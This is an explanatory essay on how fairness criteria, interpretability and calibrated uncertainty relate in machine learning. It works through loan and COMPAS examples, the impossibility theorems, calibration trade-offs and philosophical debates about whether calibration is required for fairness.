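# Fairness, interpretability and calibrated uncertainty in machine learning: separate goals, one alignment problem, or rivals?

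## What does each of the three goals ask of a model?

Machine learning fits a computer model to past cases so that it can make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, doctors to estimate whether a patient has a disease, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The people who build, regulate or live under these systems want more than accuracy. They want the model to be fair, which usually means that it does not put one social group at a disadvantage. They want it to be interpretable, so that a person can understand how it reaches its outputs. They also want it to be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70% of the applicants it rates as 70% likely to repay should repay.

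Fairness, interpretability and calibrated uncertainty may be separate goals, each with its own methods and literature. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021) come close to this view in *On Fairness and Interpretability* when they observe that fairness and interpretability "have remained largely distinct in technical pursuits". A more ambitious view is that all three are parts of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour accord with the intentions or values of the people it serves or affects. Or the goals may be rivals, so that a designer has to give up some of one to get more of another. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) collect many such conflicts in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, though they also find places where the goals help each other. Choosing between these views requires defining the terms first, because they have narrower meanings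 in the theorems and experiments than in ordinary speech.

### Scores, errors and groups

Suppose that 100 people take out loans and 60 of them repay. Repayment is the outcome the model has to predict, and the share of people for whom the outcome occurs is the base rate, here 0.6. A score is a model's estimate of the probability of the outcome in a given case. One model gives a score of 0.9 to 50 of these people and 0.3 to the other 50. In the high-scoring half, 45 people repay, and in the low-scoring half, 15 do.

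A lender has to turn the score into a yes or a no, and the usual way is a threshold. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Fairness and machine learning*, a standard textbook, explain that the best decision rule generally takes this form. The threshold sits at one half if both kinds of mistake cost the same, and higher if lending to someone who defaults costs more than turning away someone who would have repaid. With a threshold of 0.5 the example gives four counts:

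| | Repaid | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts repayment (score 0.9) | 45 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Model predicts default (score 0.3) | 15 false negatives | 35 true negatives |

The model is right about 80 people in 100. Its false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom it wrongly expected to repay, 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Its false negative rate is the share of repayers whom it wrongly expected to default, 15 out of 60, or 25%. Both rates group people by what they did. Grouping them by what the model predicted gives different numbers. Of the 50 people it expected to repay, for example, 10% did not. Much of the dispute over fairness is about which grouping matters. "Positive" means repayment here, but an analyst predicting default would call default the positive outcome, which swaps the two error rates.

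A group is a set of people who share some characteristic, such as race or sex. Some characteristics raise more concern than others. The textbook's chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who rejects left-handed applicants. People might find this merely arbitrary. But if handedness shut people out of jobs, housing, credit and schooling all at once, it would deserve the attention that race and gender get because whole societies have been organised around them.

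### Calibration is not accuracy

Write Y = 1 for repayment and R for the score. The model is calibrated if, for every value r that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r.

In words, among all cases with score r, a share r have the outcome. The model above passes, since 45 of 50 is 0.9 and 15 of 50 is 0.3. A model that gives all 100 applicants a score of 0.6 also passes, since 60 of them repay, but its scores don't help the lender decide whom to lend to.

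Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, prove that neither calibration nor accurate classification implies the other. They imagine a population with two equally common types of case, where the first type always has the outcome and the second never does. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold on it misclassifies half the cases. A model that gives the first type 0.51 and the second 0.49 classifies every case correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but its scores are far from the true probabilities of 1 and 0.

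The chapter *Classification* also warns readers not to take a calibrated score as an individual probability. The lazy model is calibrated even though it gives 0.6 to an applicant from the half in which only 15 of 50 repay.

To tell the two lending models apart we need a measure that rewards more than calibration. The oldest is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and what happened, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. (The name is a nuisance: a Brier score grades a whole set of forecasts, and lower is better.) For the constant model it is

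(60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24.

For the two-valued model it is

(45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15.

Weather forecasters have long known where the difference comes from. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

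Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on the applicants, so no model can change it. Reliability is the average squared distance between each score and the true frequency of repayment among the people who got that score. Despite the name, a large value is bad, and a calibrated model has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared distance between those true frequencies and the base rate, so it measures how far the scores separate people with different chances of repaying, and it is zero for the constant model. In the two-valued model the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from 0.6, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty minus resolution is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

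In Siegert's derivation, the reliability term is the improvement in the Brier score when we replace each of the model's scores with the true frequency of the outcome among the people who received that score. The resolution term is the difference in Brier score between these corrected scores and a constant forecast of the base rate.

If the two-valued model becomes overconfident and gives 1.0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.3, it still ranks the applicants the same way and makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Resolution stays at 0.09, but reliability rises from zero to 0.025, so the Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.175. That is still much better than the 0.24 of the calibrated but useless model, so a good Brier score doesn't prove that a model is calibrated.

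### Why forecasters trust the Brier score

Any number of penalties shrink as forecasts improve. What recommends the Brier score is that a forecaster cannot do better by shading the truth. Suppose she believes the probability of repayment is q and states p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. A penalty with this property is a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if the honest answer is the only best answer. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play.

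A small change to the penalty can remove the incentive to report honestly. If the penalty is the absolute gap between the announced probability p and the outcome, rather than the squared gap, someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2p. She does best to announce 1, even though she is not certain.

The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Minimising it over past data amounts to maximum likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a probability model, so much ordinary statistical training already pushes models towards accurate probabilities. The logarithmic score can also be split into parts, since Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper rule contains a reliability term and a resolution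 term.

However, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, two proper scoring rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so someone has to decide which mistakes matter most for the purpose at hand. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say the forecaster's aim is to make forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated. On this view, calibration is necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient.

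### Fairness as a comparison of groups

Suppose next, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the 50 people with a 90% repayment rate all belong to one group and the 50 with a 30% rate to another. The constant score of 0.6 is calibrated for the pool as a whole, but it is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for this requirement, which is that if the same score means different things in different groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to consider the group as well as the score.

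Demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that it has two flaws. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on the second group. Second, where repayment rates differ between groups, it forbids even a perfect model that accepts exactly the people who will repay, though Hardt and colleagues think such a model can hardly be called discriminatory.

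Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalized odds, which requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group. Formally, the prediction must be independent of the group once we know the outcome. A perfect model always passes because it makes no errors. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the good outcome, so those who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in every group. Hardt and colleagues also like the incentives. If a lender predicts badly for one group, equalized odds makes the lender bear the cost, which it can recover by collecting better data.

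The loan example shows that a model can meet one of these definitions and fail others. With a threshold of 0.5, the model that gives 0.9 and 0.3 lends to everyone in one group and no one in the other. It is calibrated within groups but fails both demographic parity and equalized odds by the largest possible margin. The constant score leads the lender to accept everyone, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds but is not calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, except in some special cases, no score can have both equal error rates and calibration within groups.

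A lender usually can't avoid these problems by deleting the group from the data, because other features carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where each site visited correlates only faintly with a person's gender but many sites together reveal it quite well. Calibration and equalized odds also both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If the records reflect past injustice, a model can meet either standard perfectly and still carry that injustice forward.

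Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type oblivious because they depend only on how the outcome, the group and the prediction vary together, not on which features the model used or why. Individual fairness, proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that any two people who are similar for the task at hand, by a publicly debated measure of similarity, face similar chances of each decision. Under one causal notion, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

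### Interpretability and its many motives

Interpretability has no equation of this sort. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found many papers that called a model interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that the word covers several ideas, which fall roughly into two families.

In one family, the model itself is simple enough to follow. The strictest test is whether a person could work through every step from an applicant's data and the model's parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A lender's rule that gives 0.9 to anyone with a steady income and no missed payments, and 0.3 to everyone else, would pass. A looser test is whether each part of the model has a plain meaning. Lipton disputes researchers' frequent assumption that linear models, which add up weighted features, are interpretable by nature. Nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind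 at once, and a single weight can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age. Ferry and colleagues similarly note that people call decision trees and lists of rules interpretable when they are of reasonable size, and that what is reasonable depends on the context.

The other family leaves a complicated model as it is and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. This post-hoc explanation might highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result, point to similar past cases, or use a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. Ferry and colleagues also describe counterfactual explanations, which present a case close to the applicant's own that would have received the other answer. Post-hoc explanation avoids giving up predictive power, but the explanation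 may have little to do with how the model works. Lipton cites a system in which one model chose the moves in a game while another learned to write explanations like those human players had given, so the text could be plausible but false. People also give plausible but false explanations. Lipton's example is university admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has often disguised discrimination.

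Lipton found the motives for wanting interpretability to be "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers want to trust a model, but if trust only means confidence that the model performs well, testing its accuracy should be enough. Some want to find causes, although a model fitted to predict is only guaranteed to find associations. Others worry about what happens when conditions change. For example, one model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. Still others want to give a human decision-maker more information, or to check that decisions are fair. These aims can conflict. Doctors may accept a simple model more readily in the short run, but if a more opaque model would have predicted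 more accurately, choosing the simple one may hold back better care later.

Lipton does see a common thread, which is that people ask for interpretability when what the model was trained to optimize differs from what they care about. For example, an employer may want hiring to be ethical and legal but have no formula for either. Lipton advises anyone who claims a model is interpretable to say in which sense, and that seems to me a good rule for reading the experiments too.

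An auditor could check calibration and fairness from a spreadsheet, without access to the model. For calibration, the auditor needs a column of scores and a column of repayments, and compares the scores with the repayment frequencies. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the auditor also needs a column for group, to compare one group with another. A spreadsheet can't show whether the model is interpretable, because that depends on who is trying to understand it. Deepak P and colleagues point out that one user may find an explanation clear and another may find it opaque, so the auditor would have to show the model, or an account of it, to a person and find out what that person understands.

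## Can a calibrated score also make equal errors across groups?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS in this way. American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The tool, developed by the company Northpointe, scores each defendant from 1 to 10 and labels scores up to 4 as low risk and higher scores as medium or high.

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked criminal records to see who had a new arrest within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive here is someone whom COMPAS rated as risky but who did not reoffend. Their results for 7,214 defendants included these:

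| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated risky who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the third row showed the tool was fair, since a risky rating meant about the same thing for both races. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the scores, and that a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal would see it very differently.

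Both sides had described the scores correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a given COMPAS score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups, but that the error rates differed wherever she set the cutoff. Some critics had said ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but the imbalance remained at the higher one they suggested.

### Why the two standards conflict

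Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no better design could have removed the conflict entirely. They work with average scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. In their sense, two groups are treated equally if the average score of people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who do not. They also require calibration within groups.

If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. For example, if 50 members have a score of 0.9, their scores add up to 45, and calibration means that 45 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to the number of members who have the outcome. Dividing these two equal totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate.

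We can also calculate that average from x and y. A share p of the group has the outcome and averages x, and the rest averages y, so

px + (1 − p)y = p,

which rearranges to

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

The left side is the amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of a perfect 1, and the right side is the amount by which everyone else's scores exceed a perfect 0. In a calibrated model, the two amounts are equal.

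Suppose one group has a base rate of 0.5 and the other 0.2. The equation becomes y = 1 − x in the first group and y = (1 − x)/4 in the second. If people with the outcome average 0.9 in both groups, then people without it average 0.1 in the first group and 0.025 in the second. The two values of y are equal only if x = 1, which makes y = 0. Since scores must lie between 0 and 1, these averages require a perfect predictor, which gives everyone with the outcome a score of exactly 1 and everyone else a score of exactly 0.

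The same argument works for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and many pairs of x and y solve it. For example, a model could give everyone the base rate as their score.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the predictor knows the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of recorded features. Collecting more cases with the same features would therefore not help unless those features fully determine the outcome.

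### The same conflict with yes-or-no predictions

Chouldechova reached a similar result for predictions that are simply yes or no. Her version uses precision, the share of people predicted to have the outcome who do have it. This is the third row of the COMPAS table. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

The formula follows from counting people. A tool might have a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 4,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 2,000 people have the outcome and the tool flags 1,400 of them. At a precision of 0.8, it must flag 1,750 people in total, so 350 are false positives, or 17.5% of the 2,000 people without the outcome. In the second group, 800 people have the outcome and the tool flags 560 of them. It flags 700 people in total, so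 140 are false positives, or 4.4% of the 3,200 people without the outcome.

A designer could require a false positive rate of 17.5% in the second group too. The tool would then flag 560 people who have the outcome and 560 who do not, so its precision in that group would drop from 80% to 50%.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the whole sample's precision of 61% and false negative rate of 37% for both races, its false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants by Chouldechova's formula. The actual gap was somewhat larger, but most of it is what we would expect from the difference in recorded base rates. Those base rates measure arrests, and arrest rates may differ from crime rates. They were also affected by an error in how ProPublica built its dataset. *ProPublica's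 COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the error and lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error also affected precision, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

The gap can cause harm even though it has a statistical explanation. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people rated high risk get a longer sentence than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence would differ between the races by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the extra time is one year, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants in it.

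Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds a third standard, equal harshness, which compares the number of people flagged in each group with the number who have the outcome. COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as risky and 51% reoffended, while it rated 35% of white defendants as risky and 39% reoffended. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a tool that meets one of the three standards (equal error rates, equal predictive value or equal harshness) must fail the other two, unless it is perfect or gives everyone the same answer, so any realistic tool will look biased by some measure. Miconi warns against using this result to excuse obvious injustice, because an observed bias can still be real.

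### An exception at a single threshold

These proofs leave a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof is about average scores, and Chouldechova's formula is about precision. As Chouldechova points out, a calibrated score does not have to give equal precision at a given cutoff, because scores above the cutoff may be distributed differently in each group. This means that a score can be calibrated within groups and still have equal error rates at one threshold. Here is an example with 100 people in each group:

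| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.90, given to 50 people, 45 with the outcome | 0.69, given to 26 people, 18 with the outcome |
| Lower score | 0.10, given to 50 people, 5 with the outcome | 0.03, given to 74 people, 2 with the outcome |

Apart from rounding, every score matches the true frequency. With a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 10% in both groups (5 of 50 and 8 of 80), and so is the false negative rate (5 of 50 and 2 of 20). But precision is 90% in group A and 69% in group B. The average scores differ too, as they must. People with the outcome average 0.82 in group A and 0.63 in group B. If the threshold rises to 0.8, the model flags no one in group B and the error rates are no longer equal.

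The example also relies on an odd pattern, in which the scores of the two groups alternate from lowest to highest. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) studies a more common pattern. Two groups' score distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio if the share of group A with a given score, divided by the share of group B with that score, never falls as the score rises. Camp also assumes that a given score means the same thing in both groups and that higher scores mean higher risk. Under these conditions, at every threshold that splits the groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, so neither rate can be equalised.

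Camp also proves that the gaps have a minimum size. Either the groups' false negative rates differ by at least the same factor as their base rates, or their false positive rates differ by at least the same factor as their shares without the outcome. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, one group would have at least 2.5 times the other's false negative rate, or one would have at least 1.6 times the other's false positive rate. For COMPAS, the minimums are about 1.3 and 1.25. Camp confirms that the COMPAS scores follow the pattern, and the ratios in ProPublica's table are well above both minimums, at about 1.7 and 1.9.

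Camp doubts that error rates are much use for detecting unfairness, and gives the example of a county where the police start arresting many more Black residents for minor offences. The new defendants are mostly low risk, so COMPAS rates few of them as risky. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls as a result, and the unfair arrests would make the county look fairer by this measure.

### Equalising one kind of error

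A designer who wants to keep calibration might settle for equalizing one kind of error across groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show when this is possible and what must be given up. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they use average scores, defining the false positive rate as y and the false negative rate as 1 − x.

For a calibrated model, the equation p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y fixes the ratio between these two errors. On a graph with one error on each axis, all the calibrated models for a group lie on a straight line from the origin, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where both errors are zero. A designer who cares only about false positives can still pick a point on each line with the same value of y. The designer could instead equalise false negatives,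 or a weighted sum of the two errors, but equalising more than one of these at once requires a perfect predictor.

If the designer already has the best available model for each group, the only way to equalize the errors is to make the better model worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by randomly choosing some members of the group with the lower error and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The model stays calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate.

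In the earlier example, y was 0.1 in the group with base rate 0.5 and 0.025 in the group with base rate 0.2. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.2 would raise its y to 0.2, an increase of 0.175. Matching the first group takes an increase of only 0.075, so the designer has to replace the real score with 0.2 for 43% of the second group (0.075/0.175). This lowers the average score among people in that group who have the outcome from 0.9 to 0.6. If the score decides who gets medical treatment, for example, many ill people in the second group would become harder to recognise, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

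Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors. They are uneasy about the result because the method harms one group without helping the other and chooses at random whom to harm. Another calibrated method might spread the harm more evenly within that group but could not reduce the total.

They tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** The models used 14 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the aim was to equalise false negatives between women and men. The method worked, but it increased the gap in false positives between the sexes and raised the overall error.
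- **Heart disease.** The data covered 906 adults, and the aim was to equalise a weighted sum of errors between middle-aged people and seniors, in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The original models already had almost equal costs, so the method changed little. The two groups still faced different mixes of errors.
- **Reoffending.** The aim was to equalise false positives between Black and white defendants, starting from the COMPAS scores. This turned out to be impossible. Even if every white defendant had received the white base rate as a score, the average score of white non-reoffenders would still have been lower than that of Black non-reoffenders.

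In all three cases, Pleiss and colleagues could roughly match both error rates across groups if they gave up calibration. They conclude that choosing one goal may often be wiser than pursuing a weakened version of both. For COMPAS, they think the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants by using more data or more informative features.

### Ways to soften the conflict

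The theorems are about exact equality, which few people who use these tools insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all the conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can still allow sizable differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They set a tolerance for each measure and map all the combinations of error rates that satisfy every tolerance. A designer can do this before training a model, because the base rates are already in the data.

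Chouldechova's formula shows why approximate equality is possible when the gap in base rates is small. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the first group has a precision of 80%, a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 17.5%. If the second group has the same false negative rate and a precision of 78%, its false positive rate is 13.2%, so the groups differ by less than five points on each measure. If the second group's base rate is 0.2, they can't be that close on all three. Even with precision and the false negative rate both five points lower than in the first group, the second group's false positive rate is only about 6%, compared with 17.5% in the first.

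In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found that equality was also often easier to reach when there were few places to fill, such as loans or job interviews. One reason may be that a tool that flags few people has a low false positive rate in every group, so the differences in percentage points are small. Suppose that COMPAS flagged so few people that it missed 80% of reoffenders in both groups, with a precision of 63%. The false positive rates would be about 12% for Black defendants and 8% for white defendants, within five points of each other. But a Black defendant who would not reoffend would still be 1.6 times as likely to get a risky rating as a white one. So whether the tool passes can depend on whether its designer measures the gap as a difference or as a ratio.

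Another option is to keep equal error rates and require something weaker than calibration. A criterion called Spanning requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. For example, it rules out a model that gives everyone in a group a score above 0.25 when only 25% of the group reoffend. In the table with groups A and B, suppose the model uses the scores 0.9 and 0.1 in both groups instead of lowering them for group B. The average scores x and y are now equal across groups, and both base rates lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the model satisfies Spanning. But the same score now means different things in the two groups, since 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance in group A and a 69% chance in group B. Spanning is so weak that it was proposed only as one necessary condition of fairness among others.

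The designer can also interpolate between the two solutions. If each person in group B gets the average of the calibrated score and the equal-error score, the gap in average scores among people with the outcome halves, from 0.19 to 0.10. The higher score in group B becomes 0.80, though the people who receive it have a 69% chance of the outcome. The designer can weight the two scores differently, but any mixture leaves the score somewhat miscalibrated and the errors somewhat unequal.

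The philosopher Fabian Beigang argues in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023) that equalized odds and equal precision no longer conflict if both are modified using a technique called matching. Matching means building a dataset in which the groups have similar characteristics, as *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, explains. Suppose that in both groups 70% of people with a long criminal record reoffend and 20% of people with a short one do. If 50 of 100 people in the first group have a long record but only 20 of 100 in the second, the base rates are 45% and 30%. If we compare 20 people with long records and 50 with short records from each group, both base rates are about 34% and the theorem no longer applies.

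However, this comparison leaves out 30 people with long records from the first group, and it treats the difference in records as irrelevant to fairness. If the police had recorded more offences by one group for the same behaviour, matching on records would hide that injustice. Choosing which characteristics to match on is therefore a moral decision as well as a statistical one.

In *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang argues that under realistic circumstances any counterfactually fair algorithm, one whose decision would stay the same if the person's group were different, will violate both equalized odds and equal precision. To avoid this conflict, we would have to give up one of four assumptions about fairness that each seem plausible.

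All of these proposals take the base rates and the quality of the predictions as given. People can change both over time, so a court may later be able to do what is impossible this year. The philosopher Otto Sahlgren is cautiously optimistic that this makes fairness feasible in particular local decisions. Eva Erman, Markus Furendal and Niklas Möller reply that feasibility matters but has a limited role in judging whether an algorithm is fair.

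If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, then Broward County had no duty to achieve both calibration and equal error rates with the scores it had in 2013. It could still have had a duty to look for better information about defendants for whom COMPAS made poor predictions, or to stop using the scores for decisions where a false positive does serious harm. A defendant who spent longer in jail because of a false positive might reasonably feel wronged, even if any other tool would have made as many mistakes about other defendants.

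## Is calibration itself a requirement of fairness?

If fairness requires calibration within groups, the goals of fairness and calibrated uncertainty partly coincide. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates would also look less serious, because a designer might give up equal error rates without giving up any fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden comes close to this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He examines eleven proposed statistical criteria and argues that fairness could require only calibration within groups.

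### People, coins and rooms

Hedden invents a predictor that is plainly fair and checks which criteria it fails. He invents one because people disagree about whether any real predictor is fair. If even one fair predictor fails a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.

Hedden imagines a population in which each person receives a coin at random and then goes to room A or room B, also at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on the label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and the rooms play no part in the predictions, so Hedden concludes that nobody is treated unfairly because of their room.

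In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have 0.6 coins and 10 have 0.4 coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, but the rooms differ in other ways:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
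| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Each row shows a violation of one criterion. The predictor fails two more criteria, which compare ratios such as the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate. It meets only calibration within groups.

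The gaps arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. The resolution of the scores is about 0.09 in room A and 0.01 in room B. To equalise the average scores and keep calibration, a designer could use the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which randomly replaces some people's scores with the base rate. About 18 of the 20 people in room A would get a score of 0.5 regardless of their labels, and nobody in room B would be better off.

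Hedden argues that his example doesn't depend on coin-toss guesses being harmless, because even if the predictions carried prizes and penalties, nobody would be worse off because of their room. He also argues that the example doesn't need coins. We could take any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults and randomly assign the borrowers to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up where. Some borrowers may have become poor through injustice, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

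Hedden accepts that race is very different from a room number, because race has been a basis of oppression and influences the features that algorithms use. But he needs only one fair case that violates a criterion to show that fairness doesn't require it, and he allows that failing a criterion may still be some evidence of unfairness. His case doesn't test calibration, though, because the labels give the true chances and a predictor that copies them is always calibrated. Hedden therefore has to defend calibration in another way.

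### Does it matter that people are not coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that it matters morally whether a prediction about someone is based on their own past behaviour or on other people's. A coin's bias can be estimated by tossing that coin many times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to estimate the risk from what other people did. They imagine two car insurers, one that sets a driver's premium from her own record and another that sets it from the accidents of people of her age and sex. The second insurer may charge a careful driver more because of how other people drive.

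Several philosophers hold that we have a duty to treat people as individuals, which the second insurer seems to breach. The duty is not absolute. An emergency doctor, for example, should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so improves the patient's chance of survival. But if predicting from other people's data needs a justification, the benefit to society might not be enough. Viganò and colleagues suggest that the harm from wrong predictions may also have to fall proportionately on different groups, and that equal error rates could make it proportionate. They don't claim to know which criterion is right.

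This reply limits the scope of Hedden's argument but does not refute it. Hertweck (2023), in a summary of *People are not coins*, writes that she and her co-authors dispute the argument's relevance for practitioners, not its correctness. An example in Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* casts doubt on even this narrower claim. Fleisher imagines that the coins come from a factory where every coin in a production run has the same bias. The coins are labelled according to how others in their run have landed, and the tosses decide who receives a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The predictions now rely on other people's coins and have real consequences, but they still seem fair. The same is true of Hedden's borrowers, since an algorithm that predicts defaults learns from other borrowers.

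In all these cases, though, the groups are random, so the cases don't show whether equal error rates matter between groups that a society has treated unequally. Viganò and colleagues leave open the possibility that they do matter there, but someone would still have to show that fairness requires them.

### Should a score mean the same thing for everyone?

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that a given score should be equally strong evidence whoever it is assigned to. If a score of 0.8 corresponded to an 80% risk in one group and a 60% risk in another, a judge who relied on it would in effect treat people differently because of their group.

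As Hedden notes, this reasoning supports only part of calibration. If a score of 0.8 corresponded to a 70% risk in every group, it would be inaccurate but would still mean the same thing for everyone. Fairness may therefore require only that each score correspond to the same frequency in every group, while accuracy requires that the frequency match the score.

Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a fair predictor should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A score can then be calibrated within each room only if it is based on the room, and Hedden would be inclined to base it on the room. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a real case. Women are typically less likely to commit another violent crime than men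 with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men for this reason.

The philosopher Lily Hu thinks the argument from meaning rests on a mistake. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu points out that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score can be calibrated in some of them and not in others. Her example has eight equally large groups, and everyone in them has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome:

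| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women have the outcome.

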